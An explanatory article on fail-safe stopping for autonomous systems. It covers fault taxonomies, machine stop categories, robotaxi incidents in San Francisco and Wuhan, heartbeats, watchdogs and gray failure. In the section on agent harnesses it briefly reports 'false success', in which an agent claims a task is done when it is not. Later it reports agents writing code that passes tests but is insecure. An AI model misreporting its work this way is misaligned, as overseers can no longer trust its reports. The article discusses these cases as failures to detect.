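# Fail-safe stopping for autonomous systems: saved state, recorded evidence and reduced operation by risk class

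## What does it mean for an autonomous system to fail safely?

A system fails safely if, when something in it breaks, it ends up in a condition that does no unacceptable harm. For example, a robot arm might lock in place, or a program might halt before it sends a wrong order. Much of the vocabulary of fail-safe design comes from people who built fault-tolerant computers, cars and nuclear plants. It now also has to cover autonomous systems, which are vehicles, robots and programs that choose and carry out actions for long stretches without a person approving each step. Some of the old definitions don't fit the newest of these systems well, namely software agents built on language models.

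### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failure, error and fault, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

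If a self-driving warehouse cart measures the distance ahead with a single sensor, a loose cable on that sensor is a fault. An error is a wrong value in the cart's memory, such as eight metres of clear space when a pallet stands two metres ahead. A failure occurs when the cart drives into the pallet.

None of these steps automatically leads to the next. The cable may sit loose for weeks before a bump breaks the contact, and until then the fault is dormant. The wrong number may do no harm if a fresh reading overwrites it before the steering software uses it. Most techniques for failing safely act between error and failure, when a check can still find the wrong state before it affects what the system does.

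Whether an event is a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The sensor's failure is a fault in the cart, and the cart's failure, a blocked aisle, is a fault in the warehouse. The claim that "the system failed safely" therefore means little unless it specifies the system.

### Where a failing system can end up

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Both definitions depend on how much risk people will accept and what counts as harm. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, counts only injury and damage to health. Under that definition, a program that emptied a company's bank account would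 be safe, so for software agents harm must also include loss of money and data.

Suppose the cart's cable comes loose during a run, and the software detects implausible readings, cuts the motor and lets the brakes hold the cart. The cart is fail-safe for this fault because the failure led to a safe state. It is fail-stop if it halts and others can tell that it has halted, for example because the fleet computer lists it as stopped and routes the other carts around it. The two properties often occur together, but a cart that stops across a fire exit and reports that it has stopped is fail-stop without being fail-safe.

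With a second sensor, the cart can be fail-operational, meaning it keeps performing a necessary function after the failure, at least for a limited time. It switches to the second sensor and finishes the delivery. If it has no full replacement, it might still degrade gracefully, which means continuing in a planned, announced mode with fewer functions while keeping the required protections. For example, it might fall back on a short-range bumper sensor, slow to walking pace, keep out of aisles where people work and report that it is running in a reduced mode.

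The last and worst possibility is a silent failure, where no signal of the fault reaches anyone who could act on it. The dead sensor's last good reading stays in memory, nothing checks it, the dashboard stays green and the cart keeps driving.

Authors disagree about what these terms mean. Stolte and colleagues found publications in which a fail-operational system continues its job normally after a fault, and others in which it keeps going only long enough to reach a defined state. Their own scheme assigns each combination of faults *f* a value *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified functionality, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides it, and −1 otherwise. A value of 0 means the system is fail-safe, and −1 means it is fail-unsafe. If the value is 1, they compare the system's remaining performance with the nominal performance of a fault-free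 system. The system is fail-operational if its performance is at least nominal and fail-degraded if it is lower. This definition of "fail-operational" is stricter than the one above, which is closer to that of Kopetz, a real-time systems author they cite, who requires only a minimal level of service.

A system is fail-safe only for particular combinations of faults. Whichever terms one prefers, the scheme is useful because it specifies those combinations, as *f*. The cart that can handle a dead sensor may not be able to handle a dead sensor and worn brakes together, and Stolte and colleagues point out that one uncovered combination invalidates a claim about the whole system.

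Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that no output arrives at all, and "unsignaled failure" to mean a failure that nobody is told about. The difference matters because another system that expects regular messages can notice when they stop, while plausible but wrong messages are much harder to spot.

### The fail-stop processor

The demand that others can detect a halt goes back to an idealised computer. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed designing fault-tolerant systems around a processor that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, spelled the idea out as three properties:

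1. The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change of state that other processors could see.
2. Any other processor can detect that it has failed and therefore halted.
3. Its storage has a volatile part, which a failure wipes out, and a stable part, which no failure affects and which any processor can always read.

The last two are there so that the other processors can finish the work. If a job needs *N* processors and must survive *f* failures, the system gets *N* + *f* of them. When one halts, the others detect this, read its stable storage and divide its tasks among themselves. An ordinary crash guarantees less. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales define a crash failure as a server that works correctly until it halts, and reserve "fail-stop" for a server that stops in a way its clients can detect.

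Many systems treat a machine as halted if it has sent no message for a set time, such as thirty seconds. Schneider warns that such timeouts require synchronised clocks. Otherwise two processors might disagree about whether a third has halted, and the consequences can be disastrous if it has not. For example, a standby machine could take over a job from one that was merely slow, and both would then be doing it.

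Real processors do not have these properties, and Schneider thought that most were not even good approximations. No one can build a perfect one either, because with finite hardware, a finite number of failures could disable every error detector. His substitute is the *k*-fail-stop processor, which behaves like the ideal unless *k* + 1 or more of its components fail. For *k* = 1, two processors run the same program and three more each hold a copy of the stable storage. Whenever the program writes to stable storage, the storage processors compare the two requests and store the value if they match. If the requests differ, or one is missing, the storage processors signal both copies of the program to halt and set a variable called *failed*, which any other processor can read. Two copies of the program are enough to expose a disagreement, but the storage needs three so that a correct majority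 remains after one is lost.

Halting when two copies of a system produce different values catches faults that affect the copies separately. A programming mistake in both copies would produce the same wrong value twice, so the system would not halt. Avižienis and colleagues write that identical copies suit hardware that fails independently, while lasting design faults call for separately designed copies.

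### What autonomy changes

Much of safety engineering relies on a person to step in. When cruise control drops out, for example, the driver can take over. Stolte and colleagues note that at Level 4 and above on the car industry's automation scale, designers can no longer use the driver as a fallback. A program that runs overnight has the same problem, because the person who would have noticed something odd is asleep.

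Autonomous systems also operate in less predictable surroundings. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) reports on the drafting of the fail-safe design standard that has since been published (IEEE, 2024). It traces failures of autonomous systems to environmental stress, the system's inadequate models of its environment and component wear. An inadequate model is harder to catch than a worn part, because every component may be working as its designer intended.

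In Schneider's construction, the check happens at the write to stable storage because the effects of a failure can become visible only when that storage is read. A program that sends emails or moves money also has effects outside that storage, and restoring its memory to an earlier point does not undo them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) accordingly widens the definition of failure for such systems to include correct results reached through an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy. It also widens the definition of success, so that a system behaves reliably if it finds its own reasoning incomplete and passes the case to a person.

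Whether a state is safe also depends on the situation. A car that pulls over after a fault has reached what the standards call a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, but other road users still have to adapt to it. Stolte and colleagues give a smaller example, a car in which two electric motors share the steering. If motor A fails and goes limp, it is in a safe state, but the safety of the steering as a whole depends on motor B. If B can deliver the full steering force alone, the system is fail-operational. If B is weaker but can still steer the car safely, the system is degraded. If B is too weak even for that, the car is unsafe even though motor A failed safely. Kopetz, again in their summary, makes the general point that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. Knowing that a program has stopped is therefore not enough to tell whether whatever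 it controlled is safe.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model and a harness. The model produces text and is stateless, so it carries nothing over from one call to the next (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). To act, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a function and fills in the values, such as a payment function with an account number and an amount. The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It reads the tool call, runs or blocks the function, and returns the result to the model as more text. This cycle repeats with no person in between. The harness also governs where state is stored, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop, according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026).

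Stopping an agent safely is therefore mostly a matter of harness design. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, counts code as a harness only if it has at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. This condition is meant to guard against false success, in which an agent claims that a task is done when the actual state shows that it is not. De Macedo considers asking the model not to do this the weakest control, and argues that ordinary code should compare the claim with the actual state. A second copy of the same model would be a doubtful substitute for that code, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on one model strongly tended to fail together. The checking code can also break, so its designers have to choose whether a broken check blocks the action (fail-closed) or allows it (fail-open).

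### Five hundred invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent 500 supplier invoices to pay overnight. The model reads each invoice and writes a tool call with the supplier's account and the amount. The harness then sends the payment order to the bank, waits for the reply and records the result in a ledger on disk. The process crashes after the harness sends payment 212 but before it records the bank's reply.

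The fault might be an ordinary memory leak in the harness. The visible failure is a halt, with 288 invoices untouched. The ledger may also contain an error, depending on what happened at the bank. It has results for 211 payments and none for number 212, and it would look the same whether the order never reached the bank, the bank rejected it, or the money has already gone. Restarting the job from the last recorded result may pay the supplier twice, while starting from 213 may leave the supplier unpaid.

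The agent halted, which satisfies one of Schneider's properties. It is not yet fail-stop because others cannot yet tell that it has halted, and a scheduler that assumes a halt without confirmation might start a second agent while the first is still running. The ledger survived and others can read it, which comes close to stable storage, but the most important fact was never recorded in it.

By morning somebody at the company has to answer these questions:

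- Was halting right, or should the agent have carried on with invoice 213, whose supplier has nothing to do with the trouble over 212?
- What was saved besides the 211 results? Is there any trace that the harness sent order 212, or of what the model was working from when it wrote the call?
- Was invoice 212 paid, and how can anyone find out without paying it again?
- What can the company prove to the supplier, the bank or an auditor, if the only record comes from the program that crashed?
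- Who may restart the job, and from which invoice? A scheduler could do it within seconds, before anyone has looked at number 212.

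## When is stopping on the spot the wrong response?

Stopping can itself do harm. When the invoice agent stopped, the remaining invoices waited until morning, which probably did the company little harm. A ventilator that stops leaves a patient without air. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, so its cooling has to keep working, and an aircraft in flight has to land before it can stop. An engineer choosing an end state has to consider what the machine needs to come to rest and what will happen around it while it is stopped.

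### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops for factory machinery into three categories by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators and lets the machine coast to rest. It suits a bench drill, whose light spindle stops turning within moments. Opening a switch is enough to stop the machine this way, so the stop works even if the controller has failed.

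A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. It suits a large centrifuge, whose heavy rotor could spin for many minutes if the power were cut immediately, but which the motor can brake much sooner. The braking depends on the motor and its controller working throughout the stop, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, whether or not the braking has worked.

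A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control, but leaves the power on. It suits a robot arm that pauses with a heavy casting in its gripper, because the motors hold the casting up. IEC 60204-1 does not allow category 2 for an emergency stop, because a machine whose motors still have power could start moving again. The arm's designer must therefore find another way to hold the casting during an emergency stop. A common solution is a brake that electric power holds open and a spring clamps shut when the power goes, so that a category 0 stop no longer drops the load.

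### The minimal risk condition

The stop categories describe how a machine comes to rest but not where. The location hardly matters for a drill bolted to a bench, but if a car makes a smooth, controlled stop in the fast lane of a motorway just past a bend, the next driver may hit it.

For automated vehicles, the end state is a stable stop called the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, which defines the car industry's levels of automation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the term, the stop has to reduce the risk of a crash but does not have to make that risk as low as possible, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

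The minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that takes the vehicle to its stopping place. The simplest is braking in a straight line, which needs little more than brakes. Braking while staying in lane also needs steering and a view of the lane markings. The most demanding manoeuvre takes the car across other lanes to the hard shoulder or a parking space. It needs a view to the side and rear, the location of the shoulder or parking space, and time to wait for a gap in the traffic. A car that has lost its rear-facing sensors can still do the first two manoeuvres, but a lane change would be risky.

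A rough sum shows how to weigh these options. Let *m* be the chance of a serious collision during the manoeuvre, *h* the chance per minute of one while the car stands at its resting place, and *t* the minutes until someone moves it or makes it safe. The total risk is then roughly

*R* = *m* + *h* × *t*

Suppose that changing lanes with a damaged sensor carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, that braking in lane adds almost none, and that each minute stopped in the lane carries 1 in 100,000 more risk than a minute on the shoulder. These numbers are invented, and real ones would vary with the road and the hour. In this example, the two options are equally risky if help takes ten minutes to arrive. The car should stay in its lane if help will arrive in five minutes, but try for the shoulder if help will take an hour. The right manoeuvre therefore depends partly on how quickly help will arrive, which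 the car's sensors can't measure.

### How much time there is

A fault also sets a deadline. ISO 26262 calls it the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause if no safety mechanism steps in. Everything the system does to prevent that event has to fit inside it:

*t*(detection) + *t*(reaction) + *t*(manoeuvre) ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

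A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, needs 25 / 4 = 6.25 seconds to stop and covers 25² / (2 × 4) ≈ 78 metres. If its main power supply fails and a backup battery keeps the brakes and steering working for eight seconds, the car has 8 − 6.25 = 1.75 seconds to detect the fault and react before it must start braking.

Each half second of late detection uses up half a second of that margin and, because the car is still travelling at full speed, adds 12.5 metres to the stopping distance. If the road ahead is clear for only 100 metres, the car has 22 metres to spare, which it covers in less than 0.9 seconds. In this case the car would run out of clear road before it ran out of battery power, so the designer has to check both limits.

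The same battery wouldn't last long enough for the car to reach the hard shoulder. Pulling over from motorway speed might take fifteen seconds or more, since the car may have to wait for a gap. To let the car reach this better stopping place, the designer has to make the brakes and steering fail-operational for that long, for instance with a larger battery. Lower speed also helps, since the same braking from 12.5 m/s takes about 3.1 seconds and 20 metres.

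All of this assumes that something detects and correctly identifies the problem. In the best-documented robotaxi crash, the car stopped within two seconds, but its software then chose the wrong manoeuvre.

### A car that should have stayed where it was

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a technical root-cause analysis.

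The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds later, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It began to move again 0.05 seconds after stopping, because the collision software had registered a side impact and responded by trying to pull out of traffic and reach a minimal risk condition. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, who was by then too close to the bodywork for the car's laser sensors to detect properly.

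The car dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement, which made the left front wheel spin, and the software treated the wheel slip as a fault in the car's ability to move. At 5.8 seconds the car entered a degraded mode and slowed, and at 8.8 seconds it made its final stop. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. Remote staff in Arizona had a video link within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

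The technical report identified no hardware or software failure. The car had acted on a wrong interpretation of what had happened. Koopman concludes that after a detected collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves, and that no vehicle should move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. Earlier Cruise cars had drawn heavy public criticism for stranding themselves in traffic. He conjectures, plausibly, that the car pulled over hastily because this pressure may have led the design team to favour clearing the lane.

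In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the US road safety agency's investigation, quotes the company's description of the defect, which was that the car might pull over after certain collisions "instead of remaining stationary". The update replaced pulling over in those cases with the simpler response of staying still, and Cruise stated that it would have kept the car where it was on 2 October.

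On the day after the crash, Cruise gave different audiences different accounts of it:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The full video on 3 October, with discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, a video whose relevant part did not play, and a full copy later that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | A meeting on 3 October in which, the department said, Cruise did not disclose the dragging; the full video between 13 and 16 October |
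| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact |

Cruise's written reports were worse than the meetings. NHTSA's one-day report form asked for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the company left the dragging out of that report and did not correct the omission in the next one, ten days after the crash. The report of 2 November was the first to mention it. Koopman notes that more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew of the dragging by the time of the meetings.

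California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the second movement, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement. Cruise later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Koopman argues that operations had to shut down mainly because of how the dragging was handled, more than because of the crash. The technical lesson would have been hard to learn from the short video, since a viewer who saw only the impact would have blamed the other driver and concluded that the robotaxi stopped well. The discussion of evidence covers which recordings a system must keep and who may look at them.

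### Asking a person first

Waiting for remote assistance, as Koopman recommends, works only if someone answers. A small team can normally handle collisions because they are rare and mostly unrelated to one another, but a power cut affects every car in a city at once and could leave the team unable to answer them all.

On 20 December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that it affected 130,000 customers at one point and described videos of driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, the software sometimes asks a person to confirm that it has chosen the safest course. The outage caused a spike in these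 requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed.

This is the company's own account, and it omits how many cars stalled and how long they waited. But the mechanism it describes is familiar from queueing theory, and a small example shows how abruptly such a service can collapse.

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes an operator 30 seconds, an average of 1,000 × (1/60) × 0.5 ≈ 8 operators are busy, so a team of 20 is more than enough. If the lights go out and each car asks after every five minutes of driving, the company would need about 100 operators to answer without delay. Its 20 operators can handle 40 requests a minute, and each car they release drives for five minutes before it asks again. The fleet therefore settles at about 40 × 5 = 200 cars moving and 800 standing still, with an average wait of 20 minutes,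 even though all the equipment works and every stop is cautious.

If the company doubled the team, 400 cars would move. Cutting the requests to a tenth would do far more, because 20 operators can easily answer 20 requests a minute and the queue would disappear. Waymo chose to reduce the requests, and announced updates that give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and said it was now refining them to match its scale. The drawback is that each check it removes leaves a decision to the software alone. Whether that makes the streets safer depends on how often the operators used to correct the car, and Waymo published no figure for this.

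A stalled robotaxi can also block other robotaxis. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that this happened during the same weekend. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Waymo eventually acted on the whole fleet. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves so that they would not block emergency vehicles.

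### A hundred cars in live traffic

In Wuhan, the cars stopped without such an order. At about 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, the city's police began to receive calls about robotaxis stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of cars with flashing hazard lights on major roads and elevated highways, while other drivers steered around them. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic police officer who put the number at 100 or more. The police reported no injuries.

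Passengers' experiences varied. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a man who read on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. He waited ten, pressed the SOS button, got through within seconds, opened the door and walked away. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a passenger named Lu, whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. His calls kept cutting off and the SOS button did not help. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he still did not dare to get out until police and company staff reached him.

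Both passengers were in stopped cars whose hazard systems, doors and screens may all have worked. The first man could get out, but Lu was safe only as long as every lorry driver saw his car in time, and he could do nothing from inside to improve that. A designer who approves a stopped state has to say how long it will stay acceptable and who will end it. Lu's car drove itself to the shoulder two hours later, and nobody has explained publicly why it could not do so at the start.

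The cause remains unsettled. The police's preliminary finding was a system failure. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a news item, attributes the halt to a fault in the cloud system, the central computers that the cars connect to. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the event, claims without naming a source that the cars lost contact with the cloud, that this triggered their minimal-risk response, and that several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. The city's transport office had promised to publish its findings, but in early September FintecDaily wrote that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. By then the service had restarted in a few outlying districts.

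If the lost-contact explanation is right, each car did what its designers intended, and the result was bad because 100 cars did it together. In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, staying in the lane was the better choice if help came within ten minutes. Suppose the company has ten recovery crews, and each needs eight minutes to reach and clear a car. A single stranded car is gone in eight minutes, so it was right to stop in its lane. When 100 cars stop at once, the crews clear the first ten in eight minutes and the last ten after 80. For ninety of the cars, the shoulder would have been the better choice, even though neither the car nor its surroundings are any different. The stopped cars also block the roads, which slows the crews down.

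A safety analysis of a single vehicle will not reveal this, because it treats the waiting time *t* as fixed. For a fleet, *t* grows with the number of cars that stop, and a shared cause such as a lost network link can stop all of them. To limit the damage, designers can make the cars less dependent on the link, so that an outage alone doesn't force a stop. They can let a car with working sensors finish its pull-over without remote approval. Or they can check how many vehicles would stop for the same reason and plan recovery for that number.

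Chinese regulators reacted to the dependence on the link. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that they suspended new licences for highly automated cars. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes a draft national standard under which a car that loses its link or its remote help must reach a safe stop by itself. If a halt in a live lane counts as a safe stop, a hundred cars could comply and still block traffic as they did that evening in Wuhan.

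### When an immediate stop is right

The Cruise crash is strong evidence that a vehicle should not always try to get out of the way, even though Wuhan might suggest that it should. The extra manoeuvre in the Cruise crash made a serious injury worse. An immediate stop also has general advantages that a more complex response has to outweigh.

Stopping on the spot needs the least equipment, which matters when some of the equipment has just proved unreliable. A car that has received implausible readings from one sensor may have trouble with others, perhaps because they share a cable or a software error. Pulling over relies on sensor readings to find a gap in the traffic, while braking in a straight line relies on them much less. Stopping on the spot also takes less time, as the example of the eight-second battery showed. Engineers can test it more thoroughly because it varies mainly with speed,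 slope, load and road surface, while pulling over also varies with cyclists, driveways, parked cars and the actions of other drivers.

This has to be weighed against the danger of the place where the system stops, which ranges from negligible to severe. A robot in a fenced cell can stop anywhere in its reach, as long as it doesn't drop what it is holding. A warehouse cart moving at walking pace can usually stop in the aisle, though not across a fire exit. Drivers behind a stopped car have time to react on a quiet street with a low speed limit, but they may not on an elevated motorway at night. The argument for reaching a shoulder is strongest there, particularly if the car's sensors and steering are still working properly.

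Whether a car should stop on the spot depends as much on how well it can sense its surroundings as on the road. After a collision, the software's model of the scene is at its least reliable, and moving on the basis of a wrong model could kill someone. After a lost network link, the cameras and lasers may still work perfectly, and the car can check whether the way to the shoulder is clear. A single fallback for every problem will be wrong in one of these situations, so it seems better to match the response to the kind of failure. The car would stay put after a collision until a person has looked at the scene, and would leave the lane after a lost link if its own checks still pass. Staying put still requires a person who answers quickly, so an operator should reserve staff for collisions rather than leave them waiting behind large numbers of questions about traffic lights.

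An immediate halt is a sensible default when something looks wrong with the invoice agent, because stopping it creates no physical danger and, if the invoices fall due next week, a night's delay does no harm. But killing the process outright, which resembles a category 0 stop, leaves the same doubt as the crash at number 212 if it happens between the payment order and the ledger entry. If the harness can still be trusted for a few more seconds, it should finish recording the current payment, send no further orders and then exit, which is closer to a category 1 stop. If the harness itself is sending wrong amounts, it may send another in those few seconds, so somebody should cut it off at once and sort out the ledger afterwards.

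## Why do some failures go unnoticed?

A system can stop for a failure only if something detects it. The Cruise car detected an impact and braked, but its software had lost track of the pedestrian, so the car dragged her. Engineers mostly rely on heartbeats, watchdog timers and invariant checks to detect failures in a running system. These checks all test something narrower than whether the system is doing its job, so a system can pass them and still be failing.

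### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Suppose the invoice agent's harness sends one every ten seconds, and a monitor on another machine raises an alarm after 30 seconds without one. When the process crashes at invoice 212, somebody can find out within half a minute instead of the next morning. A shorter limit would give earlier warning but more false alarms when the network is slow.

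A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends it still works. Most programs consist of several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. If the thread that pays invoices waits forever for a reply from the bank, the heartbeat thread can keep running, and the monitor will report that the agent is healthy even though it has stopped paying invoices. *Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2019) gives the example of a server process with 233 live threads, for which a heartbeat gives only one result, alive or dead.

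*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 serious failures, 20 from each of five widely used server systems, in which a process lost some of its functions without crashing. In 48 of them, a function was stuck while the process could still answer heartbeats on time. In one incident the paper describes, an engineer sent the standard health query, "RUOK", to ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates the machines in a cluster. It replied "IMOK" while every attempt to write data timed out. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours, partly because confusing symptoms led developers to look in the wrong place.

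### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown, often in separate hardware, that the software has to keep restarting. If the software hangs and the countdown reaches zero, the timer reboots the computer or puts the machine that the computer controls into a safe state. This doesn't need a network or a second computer. The level of protection depends on which part of the software restarts the countdown.

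Critics of Toyota's electronic throttle control claimed that the wrong part of the software restarted the watchdog's countdown. According to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*, only a timer interrupt restarted it. The processor runs this small routine at fixed intervals, so it can keep running after more important tasks have died. EDN argues that every active task should have to check in with the watchdog. It adds that a single task handled all five of the throttle's fail-safe modes, which raises the question of what happens if that task dies. Such claims about Toyota's software come from expert testimony in a lawsuit. Koopman (2014) records that he was one of the two software experts who testified about defects in that case.

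AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), a software standard for cars, includes stricter variants. A windowed watchdog also reacts if the program restarts the countdown too early, which catches a program stuck in a loop that keeps restarting it. Deadline supervision measures the time between two points in the program, and logical supervision checks that the program's steps run in a permitted order. In the invoice harness, logical supervision could detect a second payment order sent before the reply to the first was recorded. But a program can run every step in order and on time and still pay the wrong amounts.

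### Invariant checks

An invariant is a statement about a system's data that should always hold. For the invoice job, the numbers of paid, rejected and waiting invoices should add up to 500, and the money that has left the account should equal the total of the invoices marked as paid. If the agent pays an invoice twice, the second invariant no longer holds, even though the program never paused or crashed.

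In 15 of the 100 cases that Lou and colleagues studied, the system lost or corrupted data or returned wrong results without any outward sign. They note that catching such failures usually takes a detailed specification of correct behaviour. Somebody has to write that specification, and it covers only what its author thought of. For example, if the agent pays the right amount into the wrong supplier's account, both invoice equations still hold, so checking them does not reveal the error.

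Lou and colleagues automated part of this work with OmegaGen, a tool that analyses a program's source code and generates a watchdog for it. The watchdog regularly runs simplified versions of the program's risky operations, such as writing to disk, so that it encounters the same problems. It detected 20 of the 22 real failures they reproduced, in a median of 4.2 seconds, while the best hand-written detector found 11. This works for operations that hang, slow down badly or raise an error, but it is much less useful when a write succeeds and stores the wrong number.

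Test suites have the same limit as hand-written invariants. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent frameworks write or repair security-sensitive code. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 silent failures, where the code passed the functional tests but was insecure. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

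### When the user suffers and the monitor reports health

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, proposed a precise definition of gray failure, a term already in use for a problem they had met repeatedly at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users observes that it is unhealthy while its own monitor observes that it is healthy. The user can be a person or another program. The definition picks out one of four combinations:

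| | User's work is unaffected | User's work suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports health** | No failure, or one still hidden | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Detected failure, such as a crash |

In one type of incident at Azure, a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware) lost most of its network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. The central manager that was supposed to detect such failures received the machine's heartbeats (regular signals that it is running) through a program on the same physical host. That program reached the virtual machine by an internal route that bypassed the broken connection, so the heartbeats kept arriving and no repair started until the customer complained.

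Responses designed for crashes can make a gray failure worse. In another Azure incident, a reporting bug hid the fact that a storage server was short of space. The storage manager kept sending it data, and the server crashed, rebooted and received more data. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service, which put more load on the remaining servers until they failed in the same way.

Spare equipment doesn't always help either. Suppose a request needs answers from *m* servers, and each answer travels through one of *n* network switches chosen at random. The chance that a particular switch carries at least one of the answers is

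1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*

If a request goes to 50 servers, each reached through one of 10 switches chosen at random, the chance that it uses a particular switch at least once is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The network routes traffic around a switch that crashes, but it usually keeps using one that stays up and randomly loses some of the data. Such a switch can therefore delay nearly every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one is in this condition.

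Huang and colleagues observe that gray failures often develop in stages. Their typical example is a memory leak, the fault that might have crashed the invoice agent. At first the leak has no visible effect. Then the program slows down and users notice, but the monitor doesn't detect the problem until the program crashes. An alarm at invoice 212 would therefore come at the end of a failure that may have begun many invoices earlier.

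"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" recommends measuring several signs of health instead of one, sending test requests that resemble real use, and pooling observations from many parts of the system. The test requests add load to a system that may already be struggling. The paper's claim that gray failure causes most cloud incidents is based on experience at Azure, and it gives no count of incidents.

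### An error page that became news

A server with a gray failure gives its monitor too little information. A language model can make a failure even harder to notice by turning the error into text that looks like normal output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour and documents it in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. The system has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat message.

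One of the jobs looks for themes in about 290 notes each night and sends the owner a digest. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. A malformed character in some text collected from the web made the program break off while it was writing a request to a model.
2. The server rejected the incomplete request and returned an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote the error to the same output channel that the calling script used to collect results, so the script saved the error messages as if they were findings from the notes.
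4. A second model call received the saved text, with instructions to look for themes across subjects. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about the company that hosts many of the world's open AI models.
5. The system sent this to its owner as a routine digest.

There was no crisis, no detector raised an alarm, and all the tests passed. Of the several safeguards Wu added, the most important was a redirection operator that sent log messages to a separate error channel. The model had processed the text it was given as models normally do, so the fault seems to lie more in the surrounding code than in the model.

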